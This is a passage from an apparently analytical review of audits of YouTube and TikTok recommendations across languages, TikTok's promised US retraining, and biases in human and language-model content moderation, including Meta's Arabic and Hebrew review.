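An audit shows what a platform recommends, but several different causes could produce the same recommendations. Pooled training data is one. Russia has about twenty times as many people as Kyrgyzstan, so a Russian-language cartoon can collect far more views and clicks than a Kyrgyz one, and a system trained on everyone's behaviour would learn that it is a safe choice. The videos themselves mostly seem to come from elsewhere. Ethnically Kyrgyz people appeared in only 2.7 per cent of the 4,424 Russian-language videos. (WIRED applies this figure to all the videos in the study, but about 13 per cent of those featured Kyrgyz people.)

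Escher and colleagues argue that the problem is not the supply of videos, which could have a similar effect regardless of training data. Two channels that caregivers often mentioned, one run by the state and one by UNICEF, have more than 1,300 hours of children's videos in Kyrgyz, enough for a child to watch an hour a day for over three and a half years. The researchers add that if supply determined the recommendations, most would be in English, the most common language on YouTube.

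Neither argument settles the matter. There may be enough Kyrgyz videos to fill a child's day but very few about Minecraft. Suppose there are 20 Russian Minecraft videos for every Kyrgyz one, all equally good. A search engine that ignored language would return about 95 per cent Russian. If YouTube returned 60 per cent Russian and 24 per cent Kyrgyz, Kyrgyz videos would appear at about five times their share of the supply. If the supply were equal, the same results would show a strong preference for Russian. The argument about English shows only that YouTube does not draw at random from the whole site. YouTube might first narrow the choice to languages that people in the region use, and the split between Russian and Kyrgyz could then depend on supply. Escher and colleagues themselves list the proportion of videos in each language as a possible mechanism.

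Local demand is a third possibility. In 2026, about 40 per cent of first-graders in Kyrgyzstan entered Russian-language classes, and demand for Russian-language schools remained strong in Bishkek and other large cities, according to *Балдар орусча сүйлөп, эне тилин унута баштады*, a report by Азаттык, Radio Free Europe's Kyrgyz service. Many Kyrgyz families evidently want their children to know Russian, so a model trained only on the behaviour of users in Kyrgyzstan might also recommend plenty of Russian-language content. The conflict would then be between some caregivers' values and their own community's habits.

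Changes to the experiment could separate some of these causes. Researchers could search for the same words from Bishkek and Moscow to measure the effect of location, or from Bishkek with the browser set to Russian to measure the effect of language settings. They could also compare how often YouTube recommends the Kyrgyz and Russian versions of the same cartoon to hold the content constant, though the Russian version would probably still have more views. But only YouTube could retrain its model without the records of users in Russia and see whether the recommendations changed.

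Escher and colleagues also tried to repeat the audit in Haiti, Algeria and Ukraine. They expected to find a lot of French in Algeria, a former French colony, but YouTube most often recommended recitations of the Quran. The researchers say they could not interpret this without knowing more about Algerians' concerns. Still, the result counts against any general rule that YouTube favours the language of a country's former rulers. It also fits the idea that recommendations reflect what people in a country watch, although the audit did not measure Algerians' viewing.

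### TikTok accounts that only scrolled

In *Auditing Exposure to Harmful Content on TikTok using Multimodal Language Models*, Saffari and Pierri (2026) created simulated users aged 13, 16, 19 and 40 in France, Italy and Sweden, with three accounts for each age in each country. They stated the age at registration, set each account to the local language and routed its traffic through that country. They mainly studied harmful content but also recorded the languages of the videos.

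For five days per country, between 30 December 2025 and 11 January 2026, the accounts did nothing but scroll through the main feed. In April 2026, the researchers ran the same kinds of account again and had them search for terms such as "casino" and "alcohol" in the local language, scrolling before and after. The table gives the percentage of different videos in each language:

| Country | Scrolling only: local language | Scrolling only: English | With searches: local language | With searches: English |
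|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | 11.6 | 45.7 | 37.9 | 25.5 |
| Italy | 20.6 | 30.3 | 38.7 | 23.9 |
| Sweden | 10.5 | 48.3 | 30.1 | 28.9 |

Accounts in France and Sweden that only scrolled got at least about four times as many English videos as local ones. But these accounts gave TikTok almost no information about their preferences, because a script moved on from every video after half a second to one second. A Swedish teenager who watched Swedish clips to the end would probably get more of them. Like the homepage experiment in Kyrgyzstan, these figures show what the platform recommends before it has data on a user's tastes.

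About 88 per cent of the videos recorded in the April phase came from search results, and a search in Swedish naturally finds Swedish videos. The increase in local-language videos in April therefore does not show that the feed had adapted.

The two audits also measured language differently. In the Kyrgyzstan audit, students identified the language by watching the videos. In the TikTok audit, software identified the language of the captions and could not classify between 15 and 22 per cent of the videos in the scrolling phase. A French cook's video with English captions would count as English even if she spoke French throughout. The TikTok percentages therefore cannot show that Swedes get a more foreign feed than Kyrgyz children do. Many Swedes also watch English videos by choice, so the language figures alone do not show a conflict with anyone's values.

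At least 70 per cent of the 14,093 different videos shown in the scrolling phase appeared in only one of the three countries, so the amount of English does not mean that these accounts all got the same worldwide hits.

Saffari and Pierri had an AI model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, judge whether each video in a sample was harmful under rules based on TikTok's guidelines. It flagged 39 per cent of those that the scrolling accounts saw in Italy, a higher share than in France or Sweden, and much of the excess was sexually suggestive. The model flagged 41.7 per cent of the videos that appeared only in Italy, compared with 19.2 per cent of those that also appeared in another country, and the Italy-only videos made up most of those flagged. The model agreed only moderately with Italian reviewers, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the gap is large. Saffari and Pierri could not tell whether the cause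 was the supply of Italian videos or weaker moderation in Italian.

### Half a million observations of 67 accounts

Automated collection can produce so many records that researchers can easily mistake repeated measurements for independent evidence. Ibrahim and Girmay (2026) showed how misleading this can be in *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok*. They tracked 67 real political accounts, rather than simulated users, to find out whether TikTok was hiding one side of an argument, such as pro-Palestinian or anti-Trump videos. They recorded the public view counts of the accounts' videos every hour for most of April 2026, which gave them 556,946 observations of 2,753 videos.

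When they pooled the hourly records, pro-Palestinian videos appeared to get fewer views per follower than pro-Israel ones. The p-value, which is the probability of a gap at least this large if there were no real difference, was 6.7 × 10⁻¹⁴⁷. When they instead reduced each account to a single number and compared the 25 accounts that had posted about the conflict, the p-value was 0.81. A randomly chosen pro-Israel account would have a higher figure than a randomly chosen pro-Palestinian one about 53 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if there were no difference.

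The first calculation treated every hourly record as new evidence, although a video's view count changes little from one hour to the next. Ibrahim and Girmay calculated that the 173,050 hourly records on the three topics they studied contained about as much information as 960 independent videos. The videos came from only a few dozen accounts, and one popular account can raise the figures for all of its videos.

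To check the method, the researchers randomly assigned the accounts to sides thousands of times, which removed any real difference between the sides. A sound test should still give a significant result by chance about 5 per cent of the time. The account-level test did so 4 per cent of the time, and the pooled test did so 95 per cent of the time.

The two sides also differed in ways unrelated to their opinions. The typical pro-Palestinian account had 3.6 times as many followers as the typical pro-Israel one. On this topic, accounts with more followers got hardly any more views, so an account with 3.6 times the followers would get little more than a quarter of the views per follower. Pro-Palestinian videos were also typically less than an hour old when the researchers first recorded them, so they had had little time to collect views, while pro-Israel videos were typically more than five days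 old. Most of the pro-Palestinian accounts' videos were in Arabic.

Ibrahim and Girmay could rule out large differences in view counts between the two sides on TikTok, but they had too few accounts to rule out modest ones. Their results therefore don't show that TikTok treats both sides equally. Using the same account-level test, they found that pro-Palestinian and anti-Trump videos got more likes, shares and saves per view, so the test could detect a strong effect.

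Saffari and Pierri accounted for this problem for the harmful videos in their search phase. They recalculated the uncertainty by resampling whole accounts as well as videos, and it barely changed. They could not do this for the scrolling phase because they had no record of which account received which video.

The formulas in the Kyrgyz audit don't account for which search or simulated user each result came from, so the ten results of one search count as ten independent observations. The finding about words with the same spelling probably still holds. Counting each search only once would widen its confidence interval from the published 3.53 to 6.56 to roughly 1.8 to 13, which is still clearly above 1. The interval for the extra Russian in children's searches would be about 1.1 to 2.1, so that result is less secure.

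The main weakness in the evidence for a drift away from Kyrgyz children's videos is that all 47 simulated children watched the same ten videos. If a few of those were songs that are popular worldwide in many languages, YouTube might have responded to the songs rather than to the Kyrgyz language. Running the test a thousand more times with the same ten videos would make the estimate look more precise without fixing this problem. The researchers would need to repeat the test with many different sets of Kyrgyz children's videos.

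## TikTok's retraining on United States data

TikTok's new American company has promised to retrain the app's recommender on data from users in the United States. Outside auditors cannot retrain a platform's model themselves, but this change could give researchers a natural experiment, because the training population would change while the app and most of its users stayed the same.

A 2024 law required ByteDance, TikTok's Beijing-based owner, to give up the American business or see it banned, and ruled out "any cooperation with respect to the operation of a content recommendation algorithm" afterwards. On 22 January 2026, a joint venture with mostly American owners took over. In its announcement, Silver Lake's *TikTok USDS Joint Venture LLC Established in Compliance with U.S. Regulatory Requirements*, the venture promised to "retrain, test, and update" the algorithm on American users' data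 and to keep it on Oracle's servers in the United States. The aim was national security. The German broadcaster DW quoted a memo on the deal that promised a feed "free from outside manipulation", but the announcement does not promise one that suits Americans' values better.

TikTok has about 1.9 billion users, including 170 million in the United States, according to *Tan v. Trump Motion to Amend* (Ballou, 2026), a court filing by opponents of the deal. If the old model learned from all users equally, retraining would raise Americans' share of the training population from 9 per cent to 100 per cent. But the announcement does not state how much of the old training data came from each country. If the American feed already relied mostly on Americans' records, retraining might change little.

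### What retraining could mean

Fortune (2026) reported that the venture would use only American data, but the commitment itself does not include the word "only". Engineers can retrain a model from scratch on new records or adjust the old model. Adjusting it usually takes less computation, but the model keeps some of what it learned from users in other countries, especially about users and subjects with few new records. For example, a Portuguese speaker who joins in New Jersey might still get a first feed shaped by data from Brazilian users.

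American users' records also include their reactions to foreign videos. The announcement promises a "global TikTok experience", so the model would be trained on Americans' data but still rank videos from everywhere.

ByteDance kept 19.9 per cent of the venture and still owns the algorithm, which it licenses to the venture. Silver Lake, Oracle and the Emirati firm MGX hold 15 per cent each, and affiliates of ByteDance's existing investors hold 30.1 per cent. ByteDance's side still manages e-commerce, advertising and marketing. *The TikTok saga* (Sifaoui, 2026) notes that Oracle can audit the algorithm but cannot change it alone or block updates that come from ByteDance's intellectual property. *Mandated TikTok Transparency is Needed to Protect US Users* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) adds that the licence might forbid some changes, and that a bias built into the algorithm could survive retraining.

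ByteDance's ranking weights could stay in place after the retraining, but TikTok's US venture took over decisions about content rules for American users. This change in control over moderation makes the effect of retraining harder to isolate.

### Whether it has happened

In early February, a TikTok spokeswoman told NPR that the algorithm had not changed since the new investors arrived, according to Michigan Public's *Researchers say no evidence of TikTok censorship, but they remain wary* (2026). On 6 March, the venture's general counsel wrote to the White House that retraining was under way.

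The Office of Legal Counsel's *Application of the No TikTok on Government Devices Act* (2026), a Justice Department opinion dated 16 July, cites that letter as evidence. It concludes that a 2022 ban on ByteDance's apps no longer keeps TikTok off government devices, partly because the venture was revising the app's most important software. The opinion's summary states that the venture "has revised" the algorithm, but the only evidence cited for this is the March letter, which described unfinished work. In August, the White House budget director relied on the opinion to lift the ban in *Rescission of M-23-13* (Vought, 2026).

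Senator Edward Markey (2026) complained to the venture on 29 May that it had published no timeline or progress report. He asked which models it would retrain, whether these included the core recommendation algorithm, what counted as "user data" and when the new models would go into use. None of these documents gives a date on which retraining finished or a retrained model reached users, so outsiders cannot tell whether a given feed came before or after the change.

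One petitioner in the court filing, an anonymous former ByteDance employee, alleges that the two companies still share machine learning models, software and staff. He also alleges that the venture's inexperienced data scientists work with ByteDance colleagues, some in China, to search American data, and often send those colleagues the results. According to the March letter, ByteDance staff are barred from directly accessing the protected data. Both accounts could be true if American staff run the searches and pass on aggregated results.

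These allegations were untested when the petitioners filed them on 30 March, and all three petitioners claim the deal cost them money. They also point out that the app has the same identification number in Apple's American store as in its Russian and Pakistani stores. This is weak evidence about the recommender, because one app can fetch its feed from different models on different servers. It would matter much more if the American app shared models with other countries, because the training population would then have changed only in part.

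*Decoding the Legalese* (2026) compared the 2024 and 2026 versions of TikTok's privacy policy and found that the new one no longer limits remote access by companies in the corporate group to an "as needed" basis. This removes a written safeguard but does not show that anyone's access increased.

### What outsiders measured

Within days of the takeover, users complained that TikTok was hiding videos about immigration raids, the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein and the fatal shooting of Alex Pretti, a protester in Minneapolis. *Was there censorship on TikTok after the U.S. takeover?*, an analysis by eight academics in Good Authority, tracked public posts containing related keywords through most of January and compared them with posts about recipes and the Oscars.

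Posts on every topic fell almost to zero on 25 January and then recovered, and views followed a similar pattern. Political censorship should not have affected posts about recipes, so the academics thought a technical failure was the more likely cause. Oracle said that weather had cut power to a data centre (Michigan Public, 2026).

The academics found no evidence of political censorship, but because they looked at totals, they could have missed the removal of a few posts, or a fall in anti-Trump videos offset by a rise in pro-Trump ones. Nor could they tell from totals what appeared in any one person's feed. Benjamin Guinaudeau, one of the eight academics, told NPR that they would notice if TikTok stopped showing political content altogether, but that subtle changes were nearly impossible to detect with the available data. According to TikTok, the algorithm had not yet changed. If so, the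 study could not have detected an effect of retraining.

The outage may also have affected what people saw. The court filing quotes a news report in which one user was shown only videos in Russian, a language they did not speak, and several others described the same problem. The system might have lost access to users' histories, though nobody has confirmed this. An audit comparing the weeks before and after the takeover could have recorded a surge in foreign videos caused by the outage, not by the promised retraining on American data.

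A change in who uses the app could also mislead researchers. Michigan Public reported that droves of users downloaded alternatives, but it did not say how many left TikTok or who they were. If critics of the new owners were more likely to leave than other users, the remaining data would reflect a different mix of people, and recommendations could change even if the training method stayed the same.

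Later audits do not fill the gap. Ibrahim and Girmay tracked political accounts but have no figures from before the takeover, and their view counts are worldwide totals. If a fifth of a video's views come from Americans and the American feed halves those views, the total falls by only 10 per cent. The study could rule out only much larger differences, in which an account from one side would outperform an account from the other about three times in four.

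Saffari and Pierri ran simulated users before and after the takeover, but none were in the United States, and the accounts behaved differently in the two periods. American and European accounts that behaved the same way in both periods would have given researchers a baseline and a foreign comparison.

### How to isolate the effect of retraining

A sound comparison would run the same simulated users in the United States and in a country that kept ByteDance's version, both before and after the retrained model arrived. Canada would be a good choice because its survey answers are so close to Americans'. Suppose researchers recorded the percentage of recommended videos that came from American creators:

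| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 60 | 70 | +10 |
| Canada | 45 | 49 | +4 |

The estimated effect is the American change minus the Canadian one, or 6 percentage points. The subtraction removes the effect of anything that changed both feeds equally, such as a worldwide app update or a popular American television series. The estimate is accurate only if the two feeds would have changed by the same amount without the retraining. An American election could make them change by different amounts, because Americans would post and watch more about it than Canadians would.

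The subtraction also doesn't remove the effects of other changes that happened only in the United States, including the outage and the new moderation rules. Location tracking is another possible cause because, according to the court filing, the app began collecting Americans' precise locations again after the takeover. With that data, a recommender could show a user in Tulsa more local videos without being trained on a different population.

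The baseline has to predate the retraining, so researchers can no longer collect one if the new model is already in use. The best existing candidate may be *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* (2026), for which Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues ran 323 experiments with simulated users. They started 21 new accounts a week between 30 April and 11 November 2024, and gave each an age from 22 to 24, according to PsyPost. Researchers could copy the accounts' ages and behaviour today, but the videos would no longer be about the 2024 campaign. Audits may also go out of date quickly. *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (2026) cites a paper whose title refers to the "poor reproducibility and short-term validity" of earlier findings about TikTok.

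The method in *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (2026) would help with future comparisons. It clones simulated users of TikTok's mobile app, so that two accounts start from the same history. Researchers could run one clone in Detroit and another across the river in Windsor, Ontario. Two identical accounts may get different videos by chance, so researchers would also need to run pairs of clones in the same city and check that the difference between the countries is larger than the difference within those pairs.

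To separate the effects of moderation from those of ranking, researchers could take videos recommended in Canada and try to open them in the United States through direct links. A video that does not open has probably been removed or blocked. If it opens but never appears in American feeds, the cause could be the retrained model or a moderation rule that demotes it, and an outsider could not tell which. Daily measurements would help if the retrained model and the moderation changes took effect on different dates, so an answer to Markey's question about timing would also be useful here.

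The joint venture could run a much better test by randomly assigning some American users to a model trained on worldwide records and others to one trained on American records, with the same moderation rules and ranking weights for both. Ibrahim and Girmay recommend reserving causal claims for randomised experiments on the platform itself. The venture would need to train each model from scratch several times, on equal numbers of records, because random variation and unequal amounts of data complicated the music simulations. MacCarthy and Schonander want the venture to give vetted researchers access modelled on European law, and that access might let them check such a test.

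### Groups inside the United States

Even if a model were trained only on Americans' data, most of the data would come from people outside any given American minority. Suppose a church's members make up 2 per cent of American users and almost all live in the United States. They would supply about 0.2 per cent of the records in worldwide training and 2 per cent in American training, where everyone else would still supply 98 per cent.

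Suppose the church's members engage with 60 per cent of the gospel videos they see, other Americans with 30 per cent and people elsewhere with 20 per cent. The average that shapes a new user's first feed would rise from 21 per cent worldwide to 31 per cent in the United States. This would bring the feed closer to what members want, but nearly all of the increase would come from other Americans liking gospel more than people elsewhere do. If other Americans also engaged with only 20 per cent, the average would rise only from 20.1 to 20.8 per cent.

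Retraining on United States data could make recommendations worse for groups with many members abroad. Suppose TikTok has 200,000 Vietnamese-speaking users in the United States and 60 million in Vietnam. Retraining would reduce Vietnamese speakers from about 3 per cent of the training population to about 0.1 per cent. The model would keep every record from Vietnamese Americans but lose those of nearly everyone else who watches videos in Vietnamese. A grandmother in Houston who has just joined and watches in Vietnamese might get worse recommendations, while her grandson, who watches in English, might get better ones.

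A Vietnamese American viewer's values may differ from those of viewers in Vietnam. Many Vietnamese Americans are refugees or their descendants, and a video that celebrates the fall of Saigon could be popular in Hanoi but painful to her. Retraining on American data might make the model less likely to recommend that video to her, but also less able to find her a Vietnamese cookery programme. A comparison of average American feeds would not show either effect, so researchers would need separate simulated users for each group, with viewing histories based on those of real members.

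## Labelling studies of moderation models applied across groups

A platform's moderation models are trained on the judgements of annotators, who are paid to rate sample posts. The models' scores can push a post down the feed without removing it. Retraining the recommender on a new population's behaviour does not by itself change these models.

### From annotators' votes to a lower place in the feed

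Suppose again that a minority uses a greeting that outsiders know only as a slur, and that a tenth of a company's annotators belong to the minority. If outsiders mark these greetings offensive 70 per cent of the time and members 10 per cent, an annotator picked at random marks one offensive with probability 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.64.

If the company shows each post to five annotators and keeps the answer most of them give, it will label 75 per cent of the greetings offensive. Five annotators from the minority would have labelled fewer than 1 per cent offensive. Using more annotators from the same pool makes the problem worse, and with 25 per post the company would label over 90 per cent of the greetings offensive.

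A model trained on the five-person majorities will score a typical greeting at about 0.75. If the platform halves the ranking score of any post above 0.7, the greetings will drop down the feed. If the company had instead trained the model on every individual vote, the score would have been about 0.64 and the greetings would have stayed where they were in the feed.

### Early evidence from dialect and drag

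In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) found that annotators of several widely used collections of posts tended to rate posts with features of African American English as more toxic. Models trained on these labels were up to twice as likely to call a tweet offensive if it was in that dialect or written by a self-identified African American. The researchers blamed annotators' insensitivity to dialect, and proposed drawing their attention to a tweet's likely dialect or its author's likely race.

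*Fighting Hate Speech, Silencing Drag Queens?* (Dias Oliva, Antonialli and Gomes, 2021) raises a concern about "mock impoliteness", the playful insults that LGBTQ people use to cope with hostility. Software that doesn't account for this purpose may treat the insults as abuse. According to LGBT Tech, a browser plug-in that used Google's Perspective model rated drag queens' tweets as more toxic than white nationalists'.

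Perspective will shut down on 31 December 2026, according to Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Platforms are turning to language models, which can apply a written policy to a post.

### Language models as moderators

In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested whether language models can tell a reclaimed slur from a hostile one. They used 300 posts containing the n-word, the b-word or a slur for gay men, which members of the affected communities had already labelled. They ran the posts through four general-purpose models, four systems built for moderation, and Perspective.

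The systems' agreement with the community members' majority label ranged from −0.10 to 0.30 across the three slurs, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. For the n-word, almost every system scored below zero. About 59 per cent of the posts were reclaimed uses, so a program that always answered "reclaimed" would have been more accurate than nearly all the systems. One system, WildGuard, flagged every reclaimed use as harmful, though its developers designed it to check chatbot conversations, not social media posts.

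Adding definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the prompt helped some models and made others worse. Google's ShieldGemma improved the most when the researchers told it that reclaimed language did not break the rules. But its estimated probability of a violation also fell for derogatory posts (by 0.06 on average, compared with 0.13 for reclaimed ones), so it would miss more real abuse.

However, the community members' labels are an unreliable standard. They come from an earlier study, *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (Chance, Pattichis and colleagues, 2026), in which 21 people each labelled posts containing a slur that their own community had reclaimed. Agreement among them was 0.21 for the b-word, 0.15 for the slur for gay men and 0.06 for the n-word. No model could agree closely with everyone in a group that disagrees this much. The annotators also assumed that the poster belonged to the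 community when they judged whether a use was reclaimed, while the basic prompt gave the models no context about the post.

The same study asked annotators whether they would report each post if its author were a member of the community, and whether they would if the author were an outsider. For two of the three slurs, Perspective's scores matched the answers about outsiders more closely than the answers about members. A system that scores every post as if an outsider wrote it will tend to penalise posts that members write to each other.

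Models can also make the opposite error and miss abuse of a particular group. Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, gave four recent language models test sentences that were identical except for the group they mentioned. All four models had a balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on hateful and on harmless sentences) above 95 per cent on the full test. But Hy4 Preview missed hateful sentences about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same sentences about the other six groups. For DeepSeek Flash, the gap was 4.4 points.

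The models' explanations suggest that they applied a different standard to women. They often described sentences such as "I really can't stand women like you" as personal dislike, but described the same words about another group as an attack on that group. Adding a definition of hate speech that named sex as a protected characteristic did not close the gap. It also led one model to miss more hate against immigrants, whom the definition did not mention.

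Wang and Song found little difference in how often the models wrongly flagged harmless sentences about different groups when the wording was the same. Most of the apparent difference came from reclaimed slurs, which the test included for only some groups. By contrast, *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) found that commercial moderation services often treated words such as "black" as signs of hate. The study sent five million queries to five services. The services also flagged too many reclaimed slurs, as Wang and Song's models did, and too many replies that opposed hate, while missing hate expressed in coded language. The newer models in Wang and Song's study may have learned to ignore the mere mention of a group, but the two studies tested different systems on different data.

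The choice of model can also change how much hate a platform appears to have. *Cultural Targets, Structural Frames, Binding Morals* (Ferrara, 2026) used eight language models to label comments about identity groups in Singapore. The best model matched human-checked labels 95 per cent of the time, but agreement between models reached only about 0.42. Ferrara concluded that the models could not establish how common hate was overall.

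### How much disagreement follows region or moral outlook

If people in different countries judge offensiveness differently, a moderation model trained on one country's ratings may work poorly in another. To measure such differences, Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024), in *D3CODE*, collected ratings from 4,309 people in 21 countries, grouped into eight regions. Each person rated about 40 of 4,554 English-language social media comments on a five-point scale from "not offensive at all" to "extremely offensive". The researchers chose many comments that were likely to divide people or that mentioned religion, gender or sexuality. Half the participants received a definition of extremely offensive language, and all completed a questionnaire about their moral values.

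*Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2023) breaks down the variance in the same participants' ratings. Differences between individuals accounted for 39.5 per cent, about eleven times as much as country (2.9 per cent) and region (0.7 per cent) combined. Most of the rest presumably came from the comments themselves and from inconsistency in people's ratings.

Regional averages ranged from 0.80 in Oceania and in the group that included China to 1.19 in the Arab countries, on a scale from 0 to 4. But the standard deviation within each of these regions was at least 1.19, three times the gap between the highest and lowest averages. The regional differences remained when the researchers accounted for age, gender or social status.

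Moral values explained part of the variation between individuals. People who cared more about protecting others from harm, which the questionnaire measured as Care, found comments more offensive. Their offensiveness ratings were 0.14 higher for each point their Care score was above their country's average. The equivalent figure for Purity, a concern with bodily and spiritual contamination, was 0.05. A country's average Care score had no statistically significant effect, but such an effect could easily go undetected with only 21 countries.

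Grouping people by moral values instead of region would not solve the problem. Davani and colleagues sorted participants into six clusters by their moral values, and the members of only one cluster agreed significantly more with each other than with everyone else, compared with six of the eight regions. Agreement within regions was still low, between 0.09 and 0.14, where 0 is the level expected by chance.

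Some comments divided the regions sharply. One blamed feminism for the presence of transgender athletes and students. Majorities found it offensive in the Arab countries, Latin America, North America and Oceania, but not in the other four regions, which included Western Europe and sub-Saharan Africa. The split does not follow any obvious line between conservative and liberal societies, and people may have been offended for opposite reasons. It may also be partly due to chance, because each comment had about 30 ratings, or roughly four per region, so one or two people could change a region's majority, and because the researchers picked this example for its high disagreement.

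Perspective is American software, but its scores correlated most strongly with majority votes from Latin America and the Arab countries, and most weakly with those from Oceania and the region that included China. Davani and colleagues suggest that this is because many of the people who label data online live in poorer countries. They were concerned that the scores matched North Americans' votes only weakly, because they assumed that North American websites were the main users of Perspective's English model.

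All participants said they were highly proficient in English, and all the comments were in English. The study therefore left out many of the people who differ most from English-speaking internet users and may understate the differences between countries.

Small average differences can still lead to wrong decisions about particular posts. In *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026) analysed eight sets of safety ratings, including D3CODE, and grouped countries into cultural zones using the World Values Survey. In six of the eight sets, a person's zone helped to predict their ratings even after accounting for demographics such as age and gender. The researchers estimate that if annotation ignored culture, about 10 per cent of items would be labelled safe even though people from at least one cultural background would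 judge them unsafe.

Language models could not reliably replace annotators from different cultures, but trained models could help find the items on which those annotators would disagree. A company could use these trained models to decide which posts need a more varied panel of annotators.

The same wording can also affect annotators differently. In *Who and What?*, Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026) studied four sets of labels, again including D3CODE. In the two sets they analysed in full, no characteristic of the annotators had a clear effect by itself, but in one of them, hateful words affected ratings more the older the annotator was. If that holds for reclaimed slurs, a panel of mostly older annotators could misjudge a young community's speech even with the right ethnic mix.

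### Meta's moderation of Arabic and Hebrew

In May 2021, protests over the eviction of Palestinian families in East Jerusalem led to fighting between Israel and Hamas. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's moderation decisions, later called for an independent examination of whether Facebook had moderated Arabic and Hebrew content without bias. Meta hired BSR, a sustainability consultancy, which published its review in September 2022.

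BSR found that Meta had wrongly removed more Arabic content than Hebrew content, relative to the number of users. Meta's software also proactively detected potential violations at a much higher rate in Arabic. One likely reason was that Meta had a classifier, a model that sorts posts into categories, for hostile speech in Arabic but none in Hebrew. Meta had also lost Hebrew-speaking moderators in the weeks before the fighting. Internal interviews and documents indicated that more violating content stayed up in Hebrew. Without a Hebrew classifier, Hebrew speakers therefore had fewer posts wrongly removed, but people were less protected from incitement in Hebrew.

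The Arabic classifier was probably less accurate for Palestinian Arabic than for other dialects. Palestinian Arabic is less common, and BSR thought the human reviewers whose decisions trained the model had often misunderstood it. Meta may also have sent posts to reviewers who did not know the dialect. A reviewer's mistake could remove one post and also train the model to flag others like it.

Wrongful removals also reduced the reach of later posts. Each removal could add a strike to the user's account, and the strike remained unless the user appealed successfully. Meta could respond to strikes by ranking the user's posts lower in feeds. It told users when it had made their accounts harder to find in searches, but not when it had made their posts less visible.

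Other causes were unrelated to labelling. Meta's rules against praising dangerous organisations drew on American terrorist designations, which focus disproportionately on Muslim groups. Hamas governs Gaza, so Palestinians discussing politics were more likely to break these rules. A contractor also blocked the hashtag #AlAqsa, the name of one of Islam's holiest mosques, after finding the Al Aqsa Brigade on a US Treasury list.

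BSR found no evidence of intentional bias but identified several kinds of unintentional bias, in which apparently neutral policies affected Palestinian and Arabic-speaking users differently. A group of human rights organisations disagreed, accusing Meta of "constant and deliberate actions" to censor Palestinians in a joint statement published by Human Rights Watch (2022). BSR could not measure the size of the bias because there were no figures for how much content in each language broke the rules. BSR presented the dialect errors as a possible cause for Meta to investigate.

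In its reply, Meta (2022) committed to carry out ten of BSR's 21 recommendations in full and four in part. It promised to study six more and declined one, which concerned funding legal research. Meta said it now had a Hebrew classifier, but that accurate models were harder to maintain for less widely spoken languages because training requires a lot of data. It also said that by publishing the reply it was not admitting BSR's findings.

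After Hamas attacked Israel in October 2023, Meta lowered its threshold for acting on potentially offensive content in the region from 80 per cent certainty to 40 per cent, according to Ynetnews' *Meta struggles to police rules amid Israel-Gaza war*. If those percentages were accurate, a comment that scored 45 per cent was more likely to be harmless than offensive. The Wall Street Journal's *Inside Meta, Debate Over What's Fair in Suppressing Comments* (2023) reported that Meta then tightened its filters again, but only in the Palestinian territories. It also reported that Meta's tools struggled with Palestinian Arabic and sometimes lacked enough Hebrew data to work well.

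In its final update, Meta (2025) counted 16 of the recommendations as complete. Since November 2024, it had been sending Arabic posts to the moderators most likely to understand their dialect. But it decided not to measure how much hate targeted particular groups, such as Jews or Muslims, citing limited resources. That will make it hard to tell whether the changes protect each group equally well.

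### Weighted labels, separate thresholds or one standard

One proposed remedy is to give more weight to labels from the community concerned. In the example of the greeting, this would reverse the result. *ModelCitizens* (2025) supports the idea with its finding that members of a targeted group and outsiders gave significantly different toxicity ratings. Outsiders rated content about Black people, LGBTQ people and women as more toxic than members did, but rated content about Asians as less toxic. Using members' labels would therefore make moderation more lenient in some cases and stricter in others.

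The low agreement among community members is a serious difficulty. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues found that personal history affected how people understood a reclaimed slur, so a few annotators cannot represent everyone. The right label can also depend on who wrote the post. A platform would have to guess the author's ethnicity or sexuality, or ask for it, and many people have good reason not to tell a company. In 2022, Meta raised the related concern that subjective assessments of which groups are targeted by hate speech could create "profiling risks".

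Setting a separate threshold for each group would avoid the need for new labels. Suppose a model classifies 1,000 posts in each of two dialects, and 50 in each are abusive. It catches 45 of the abusive posts in both, but wrongly flags 19 harmless posts in the first dialect and 76 in the second. Raising the threshold for the second might cut the number of harmless posts flagged to 19, but the model might then catch only 30 of the abusive posts. The people who lose protection could belong to the community the change was meant to help.

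A company can also use separate thresholds to moderate a group more strictly, as Meta did in the Palestinian territories. Muslim employees objected that this contradicted Meta's public promise to apply its policies equally around the world.

That promise reflects the case for one common standard, which is that users can know the rules and no government or majority gets its own version. Davani and colleagues also caution that a group's greater readiness to call content offensive does not necessarily mean it should have different rules. But the same rule can produce very different errors, as in the example of the two dialects, where a single threshold wrongly flags four times as many harmless posts in one as in the other. To treat both groups equally well, the company would need better training data and reviewers for the second dialect.

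Davani and colleagues also object that letting a society's values define harm can conflict with equality for marginalised people within it. Suppose 100 annotators in one country judge a post that calls gay people diseased. Seventy find it acceptable, but all five gay annotators find it offensive. Weighting labels by country would allow the post, while weighting them by the targeted group would not. Smaller communities can have the same problem. A woman who leaves a strict religious group and describes her experience may offend most of its members, and a model trained on their labels could hide her posts from others who are thinking of leaving.

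Davani and colleagues propose involving communities in decisions about AI, with international regulation protecting the human rights of vulnerable people within those communities. Under that approach, local annotators might decide whether a greeting is friendly, but could not vote to permit attacks on a minority. Someone would still have to decide which disputes communities may settle and which fall under regulation, and the annotation data offer limited help. D3CODE did not record participants' sexual orientation because the information was too sensitive, and the researchers did not analyse divisions specific to one region, such as caste. Its ratings therefore cannot show whether gay or lower-caste participants disagreed with their country's majority.

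## Comparing what a feed promotes with what its readers say they value

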